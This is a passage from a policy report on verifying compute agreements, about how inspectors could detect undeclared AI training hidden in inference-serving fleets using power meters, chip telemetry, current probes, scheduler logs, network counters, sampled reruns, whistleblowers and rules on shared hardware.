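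To catch runs made of many pieces, the regulator would have to look at jobs well below the legal threshold. Seferis and Fist suggest examining jobs of 10^24 operations or more if the threshold is 10^26. They would set the speed limit so that training a frontier model would take at least three to four years. For a run of 10^26 operations over three years, the limit would be about 10^18 operations per second, which is roughly the output of 3,000 H100-class accelerators at the example fleet's efficiency. The limit addresses slow runs because a developer that stays below it has to wait longer than Seferis and Fist think is worthwhile.

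They support the proposal by reasoning through possible cases and have not tested it on real jobs. They cannot cover a run whose parts hardly communicate, because the regulator would have no data traffic to link the parts. They considered such a run unlikely at the frontier because the experiments they cite used models of at most a billion weights on four servers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that progress in low-communication training increases the risk of structuring. Some developers have already spread parts of much larger runs over distant clusters.

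The proposal also works only if someone can tell which jobs are training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that the defence against structuring fails if customers can disguise their jobs. Their classifier, which uses readings from inside the GPU, misidentified about 3% of non-training work as training. A regulator that combined thousands of jobs would therefore include many harmless ones.

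The chance of detection also depends on who owns the sites. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) considers a run divided among one company's data centres relatively easy to detect, because the company can see all of them. Runs divided among several companies are much harder to detect, since those companies would have to share commercially sensitive records. An operator that trains in its own serving fleet has all the records for its sites, but it is also the party under inspection. An outside verifier would have to get the records from the operator or rely on its own meters.

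Shavit considers the harder case in which a government makes several companies contribute chips to one run, and proposes treating them as a single operator and inspecting chips across the whole group. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

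## What evidence besides facility power can separate training from serving?

The most useful evidence besides facility power is probably a comparison between the requests a fleet answered each hour and the accelerators it used. A large training run at night would show up as more accelerators in use than the requests required. This comparison needs only totals, but a verifier needs access to the operator's logs, chips, network, models or staff to learn what the extra accelerators were doing. Each of these reveals more about the operator's business than the totals do. Nobody has published a test of the technical methods on a working fleet.

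### Comparing requests with accelerators

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues set out a version of compute accounting that suits this comparison. The verifier counts the hours that chips were active, then calculates how many of those hours the declared work should have needed:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × achievable utilisation)

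For serving, token counts can stand in for operation counts. *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* reports that DeepSeek's models generated 168 billion tokens in one day. That is about 3.9 million tokens per GPU-hour. The table applies this rate to the example fleet, assuming that serving draws 0.7 kW per accelerator and that an undeclared training run uses 40,000 accelerators at the trough.

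| Hour | Tokens written | Accelerators needed | Accelerators busy | Expected load | Metered load | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening peak | 371 billion | 95,000 | 95,000 | 68 MW | 68 MW | None |
| Average hour | 254 billion | 65,000 | 65,000 | 56 MW | 56 MW | None |
| Trough | 168 billion | 43,000 | 83,000 | 47 MW | 75 MW | 40,000 accelerators, 28 MW |

The verifier can find the power surplus with the facility meter and the request totals alone. To count busy accelerators, it would need a meter on the power supply to each server, or something similar.

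To pass off the whole surplus as serving, the operator would have to report 324 billion tokens in the quietest hour, or 87% of the evening peak. Real batch requests could produce such a total, but a verifier could check their customers and bills.

The main difficulty is knowing how many tokens an accelerator should produce. In LMSYS's H100 test, a node could read 52,300 prompt tokens per second or write 22,300. DeepSeek processed 266 billion prompt tokens that day, not counting those whose results it had already stored. At LMSYS's speeds, the day's reading and writing would take about 3,500 node-hours, but DeepSeek used 5,442. A verifier relying on that benchmark would find 36% of the node-hours unexplained, even though DeepSeek counted only nodes assigned to serving. Longer conversations or capacity held back for bursts might account for the gap.

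The type of chip matters even more. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports 16,500 prompt tokens or 5,700 output tokens per second for a node of H20s. At those speeds, serving DeepSeek's day of traffic would take about 12,700 node-hours.

The same site's evening peak is a better reference because almost no accelerators are free for training then. If the site uses twice as many accelerators per token served before dawn as it did the previous evening, the operator should be able to explain why.

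The verifier has to trust the operator's request totals, although it can compare them with bills and the data leaving the site. Reporting them places little burden on an honest operator, apart from revealing how much business it does. China already collects some of this information. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes quarterly reports by operators, random inspections of at least a tenth of machine rooms, and official checks of electricity and traffic meters. But quarterly totals would not show a night surplus, so operators would have to report hourly.

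### Scheduler logs

When serving requests don't account for all the accelerators in use, a scheduler's logs can show which job used the rest. The logs also help establish whether the same job stopped in the morning and continued the next night, which no power meter can show.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that add up each cloud customer's compute from allocation logs, bills and usage records. Because the method is relatively invasive, auditors could limit it to customers above a set number of GPU-hours. They would also have to count an operator that trains its own models as a customer, though there may be no bills for its own use.

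Real logs can be hard to piece together even when nobody is hiding anything. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (2026) analyses a public trace from 17 production clusters that records job types, priorities and GPU-hours. Only 47% of the trace's 77.8 million run records matched a record of how long the job waited. In a narrower period with complete data, the matches covered all but about 109 of 252 million GPU-hours. An inspector who finds a gap should therefore check whether the data are complete before suspecting the operator.

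The operator writes these logs, so they are weak evidence on their own. A verifier can check them against the servers' power meters, because servers logged as idle should not draw full power. Keeping the logs costs almost nothing, but disclosing them could reveal research plans and customers' names.

### Readings from inside the chips

Chips also produce telemetry, which is data about their own activity. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine telemetry readings once a second, including power, temperature, clock speeds and memory use. The recordings cover 1,404 runs of training, serving and other work on nine Nvidia GPU models. Their classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on whether each 30-second window contains training.

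The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged about 3.1% of other work as training. It also transferred well to new hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari held out one GPU model and tested on it, the classifier was at least 99% accurate on undisguised work.

They then spent five rounds disguising training and retraining the classifier to find it. Accuracy averaged 95.2% against disguises the classifier had not seen. It was lowest, ranging from 43% to 87%, against disguises that exploited knowledge of how the classifier worked. Disguised training on several GPUs was easier to find, with a detection rate of at least 99.6%. This is encouraging for large runs, although the tests used no more than eight GPUs at a time.

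If the same error rates applied to the example fleet at the trough, the classifier would wrongly flag about 1,300 of the 43,000 serving accelerators. It would also flag nearly all 40,000 in the night block, so the run would still be obvious. A hidden run on 1,000 accelerators would be much harder to tell apart from the false alarms, especially if the false alarms came from one kind of serving and so rose and fell together.

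Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the GPU. Detailed profiling, an alternative, makes programs take at least 13 times as long. The readings also reveal nothing directly about a model's weights or its users' text.

The operator controls the software that reads the values and could make it report false ones. Rahman and Tajdari therefore assume that the chip protects its readings from tampering, signs them and runs only approved monitoring software. Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips are secure enough, because researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' hardware. If the example fleet's chips were insecure, replacing them would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 per H100 that Baker and colleagues assume.

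### A probe on the GPU's power supply

A verifier can attach a sensor to a chip's power cable instead of relying on the chip's own readings. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the supply to a single H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, taking 10 million readings a second. Their classifier first separates AI from other work, then training from serving. It reached 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

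Another 680 recordings captured training under four disguises. The classifier learned from three disguises at a time and was tested on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time, but the other only 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the brief drop in power when a model updates its weights raised that lower rate to at least 98%.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) tested these classifiers on new recordings from an H200. Some came from three runs in which training shared the GPU with declared serving. In one of those runs, neither program slowed itself down.

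| Classifier | Co-located runs | Declared prompt reading wrongly flagged as training |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without disguised examples | Missed the run in which neither program slowed down | 2.4% |
| Hardened with disguised examples | Caught all three | 100% |

The second row is a serious problem for a serving fleet. Reading prompts keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does, and large operators may assign whole nodes to it. At LMSYS's speeds, DeepSeek's mix of tokens would keep about 40% of serving nodes busy reading prompts. At the evening peak, when no accelerators in the example fleet are training, the hardened classifier would then label about 38,000 of them as training.

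Kimpson proposes checking whether the GPU is doing its declared work rather than whether it is training. His detector is built only from recordings of declared work, in this case reading prompts, writing answers and idling, and it flags anything different. It caught at least 99.9% of training windows, including five kinds of disguised training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 hidden training episodes, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

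Across 100,000 GPUs, that false-alarm rate would mean about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so a verifier would have to look for alarms that occur on many GPUs at once. Less than half an hour of the monitored time was actual serving, and the GPU was idle for the rest. Kimpson used one small model on one GPU, whereas a real operator would have many more kinds of work to record.

The recordings of declared work are the weak point. The check can raise constant alarms if they leave out a kind of serving, and it can miss hidden training if they contain training. Kimpson recommends making the recordings on several days with inspectors present, and having the inspectors later test the monitor with known training.

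The method is therefore much better suited to a group of serving-only machines than to a fleet with declared backfilling. Such a fleet's recordings must include training, and in Kimpson's tests a check that had learned from training could no longer detect similar training.

With a probe, the verifier needs to trust only its own equipment, but it must have physical access and probably a permanent presence on site. The operator has to accept up to 100,000 probes in the example fleet. Baker and colleagues suggest one sensor per rack might be enough if the verifier can tolerate larger errors.

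### Traffic between servers

Network traffic is the best evidence for telling one large run from many small ones, because the parts of a large run have to exchange results. Suppose the night block trains several copies of a model with 400 billion weights and combines their results every 2.7 seconds. In 16-bit numbers, each copy has to send about 800 gigabytes per step:

400 × 10^9 × 2 bytes / 2.7 seconds ≈ 300 gigabytes per second

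At the trough, the fleet generates about 47 million tokens per second. At four bytes per token, its answers total less than 0.2 gigabytes per second. Even if the copies combined their results only once every 100 steps, each would send about 3 gigabytes per second on average. Fifty unrelated small runs would exchange almost nothing with one another.

The counters must be in the right places, because serving can produce heavy traffic too. Aleph Alpha explains that a mixture-of-experts model sends each token to different GPUs at every layer. Heavy traffic inside a group of servers that runs one copy of such a model is therefore weak evidence of training. Traffic between groups is much more informative, though sample generation for reinforcement learning could still look like ordinary serving.

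Simple counters record only how much data passes. Baker and colleagues also consider network taps, which copy some of the data so that the verifier can compare it with the declared work. A tap on one server might carry 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only a random sample. Taps between individual chips would require changes to some of the most advanced hardware in the server. Nobody has yet found a way to confirm from the copied data that a cluster ran only its declared program.

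The operator would need assurance that a tap cannot leak its models, and the verifier would need assurance that the operator has not altered it. Baker and colleagues suggest using simple, open designs that both sides inspect. If the servers encrypt their traffic, the operator would also have to share the keys in a protected setting. Counters between groups avoid most of these problems.

### Re-running a sample of the work

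A verifier can test whether the operator did the declared work by re-running part of it. For serving, the verifier picks random requests from the operator's records and runs them through the same model. For training, it picks two neighbouring checkpoints and repeats the steps between them.

A small sample of requests can expose a large false declaration. If the operator invented enough requests to explain the whole night block, 48% of the requests recorded at the trough would be false. A random sample of ten would include at least one false request more than 99% of the time.

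The verifier must be able to recognise a false record even though honest reruns do not always match exactly. *DiFR* (2025) cites a test in which a language model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 runs, although it was set to choose the most likely token every time. Some newer methods compare the verifier's results with the operator's token by token, using the same random settings, and allow for small differences. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes one that can use 300 tokens to identify, with almost perfect accuracy, a model compressed to 4-bit numbers.

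Matching records still do not show which machines did the work, or when. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) presents a cryptographic proof that an operator has a valid record of a model's calculations, but the proof has the same limit. However, producing a valid record afterwards takes at least as much computing as answering honestly. An operator that invented half its night requests would need as many accelerators to produce valid records for them as to serve real users, so none of the claimed hours would be left for training. This holds only if the verifier also checks for duplicate requests.

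The audit records are small per token but large in total. *IMMACULATE* (2026) estimates about 1 kilobyte per token for an audit in which the auditor poses as a user, then immediately asks for proof. The example fleet writes about 6 trillion tokens a day, so it would produce about 6 petabytes of records a day. The operator could delete most of them quickly because the auditor asks for proof immediately, but keeping them for an inspection weeks later would require much more storage.

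Re-running also tightens the limit on how much energy hidden work could use, but Kimpson and colleagues point out that it cannot change the minimum energy an undeclared operation might need.

The bigger drawback is confidentiality, because the verifier needs the operator's model, code and possibly users' messages. Baker and colleagues propose a separate trusted cluster where the verifier controls the machines and the operator controls what information leaves. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten, found that only three of eight proposals for international agreements include re-running declared work.

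### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work at the site can explain what the night's jobs are for, which is the hardest thing to learn from measurements. Scheduler engineers would know which jobs return every night, and researchers would know whether those jobs belong to one model. A run that restarts every evening probably also needs staff on call.

Large AI projects involve many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. These counts probably leave out many data-centre workers and suppliers.

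Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls. Visits of equal length would make it harder for the employer to work out who had reported something. The verifier could also let employees privately read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work, so that even those who knew only part of a job could spot a false statement about it. The two sides would agree in advance what employees may disclose. To discourage false accusations, rewards could depend on independent confirmation.

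This approach needs little new technology and has precedents in financial regulation. Baker and colleagues report that whistleblower programmes contributed to about $2 billion or more in fines by the US Securities and Exchange Commission in 2023. The approach would mainly take up an honest operator's staff time and put its trade secrets at some risk.

The verifier needs at least one informed person who is willing to speak or can't lie convincingly. A government could restrict the work to a small, loyal group, and Baker and colleagues expect automation to reduce the number of people involved. Silence is therefore weak evidence that nothing happened, but inspectors can use a specific report to decide which logs and machines to examine.

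### Rules for shared fleets

An agreement can make all this evidence easier to interpret by restricting how fleets share hardware. The table shows how much spare training capacity would remain under each of four possible rules in the example fleet, where an average of 30,000 accelerators are free.

| Rule | What it makes easier to see | Spare training capacity kept |
|---|---|---|
| Declare every backfilled job | Training missing from the declaration | All |
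| Meter training and serving pools separately, with one block changing pools each night | Any training in the serving pool | 44%, or about 13,300 accelerators on average |
| Limit the network in serving-only pools | Large exchanges between groups of servers | None in a strict serving pool; small jobs only if the rule allows them |
| Forbid backfilling | Any training in the fleet | None |

**Declaration** uses none of the operator's computing capacity. It also gives the verifier a definite check, because any work missing from the declaration is a breach, whatever its purpose. But an operator could still hide undeclared training among permitted training, so the verifier would also need logs and sampled reruns, and probably network counters.

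**Separate metering** can help keep the serving load from hiding training. If a fixed block of 40,000 accelerators trains for eight hours each night, one meter can record its load while another records the serving pool's. Any sign of training on the serving meter would then be suspicious, and Kimpson's check could use recordings that contain only serving. The operator could no longer train in the scattered spare hours outside the block, and would have to empty particular rooms each night instead of choosing the most convenient servers. If accelerators could never change pools, training could not use any of the spare hours.

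**A network limit** would restrict an operator's ability to train, rather than only help a verifier detect training. If fast links existed only inside Scher and Thiergart's groups of 128 chips, LMSYS's 96-GPU serving system would still fit in one group. Serving text at DeepSeek's rate would need less than 3 megabytes per second between a group and the outside world. Training the 400-billion-weight model would normally require an exchange every 2.7 seconds, but even with a generous limit of 100 megabytes per second, each exchange would take more than two hours.

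A run confined to one group would complete only about 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP in an eight-hour night, so reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 21 years. The limit would therefore be a strong barrier to conventional pretraining while leaving most text serving and batch work intact.

A data-rate limit of 100 megabytes per second would also slow ordinary operations. Loading a model with 671 billion 8-bit weights would take almost two hours. Limiting only outgoing data would avoid this delay and still hinder training, because training groups have to send results as well as receive them. Inspectors would need to check the cabling for connections that bypass the limit. Future models may need larger groups, and training methods that communicate less could make the limit less effective.

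**A ban on backfilling** would be simple, because the operator could not explain away training as a permitted night job, but it would waste the most hardware. The operator would need about 30,000 more accelerators running around the clock to replace the lost training capacity, and the agreement would have to monitor those too. Batch requests could still fill the night, so the verifier would still have to distinguish them from hidden training.

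For an operator that wants to do large training runs in its serving fleet, the best compromise seems to be declaring those runs and metering the night block separately. Network limits make more sense for sites that will only serve users. A ban is hard to justify for fleets in general, because it costs the most and still depends on the same evidence.

All four rules need a clear definition of training. *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that existing compute thresholds typically make no assumptions about serving, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and serving may become unreliable. Sample generation for reinforcement learning is already on that boundary. If the rules count it as serving, an operator could spend most of a reinforcement-learning run's machine time in a serving-only pool without breaking any of the rules.
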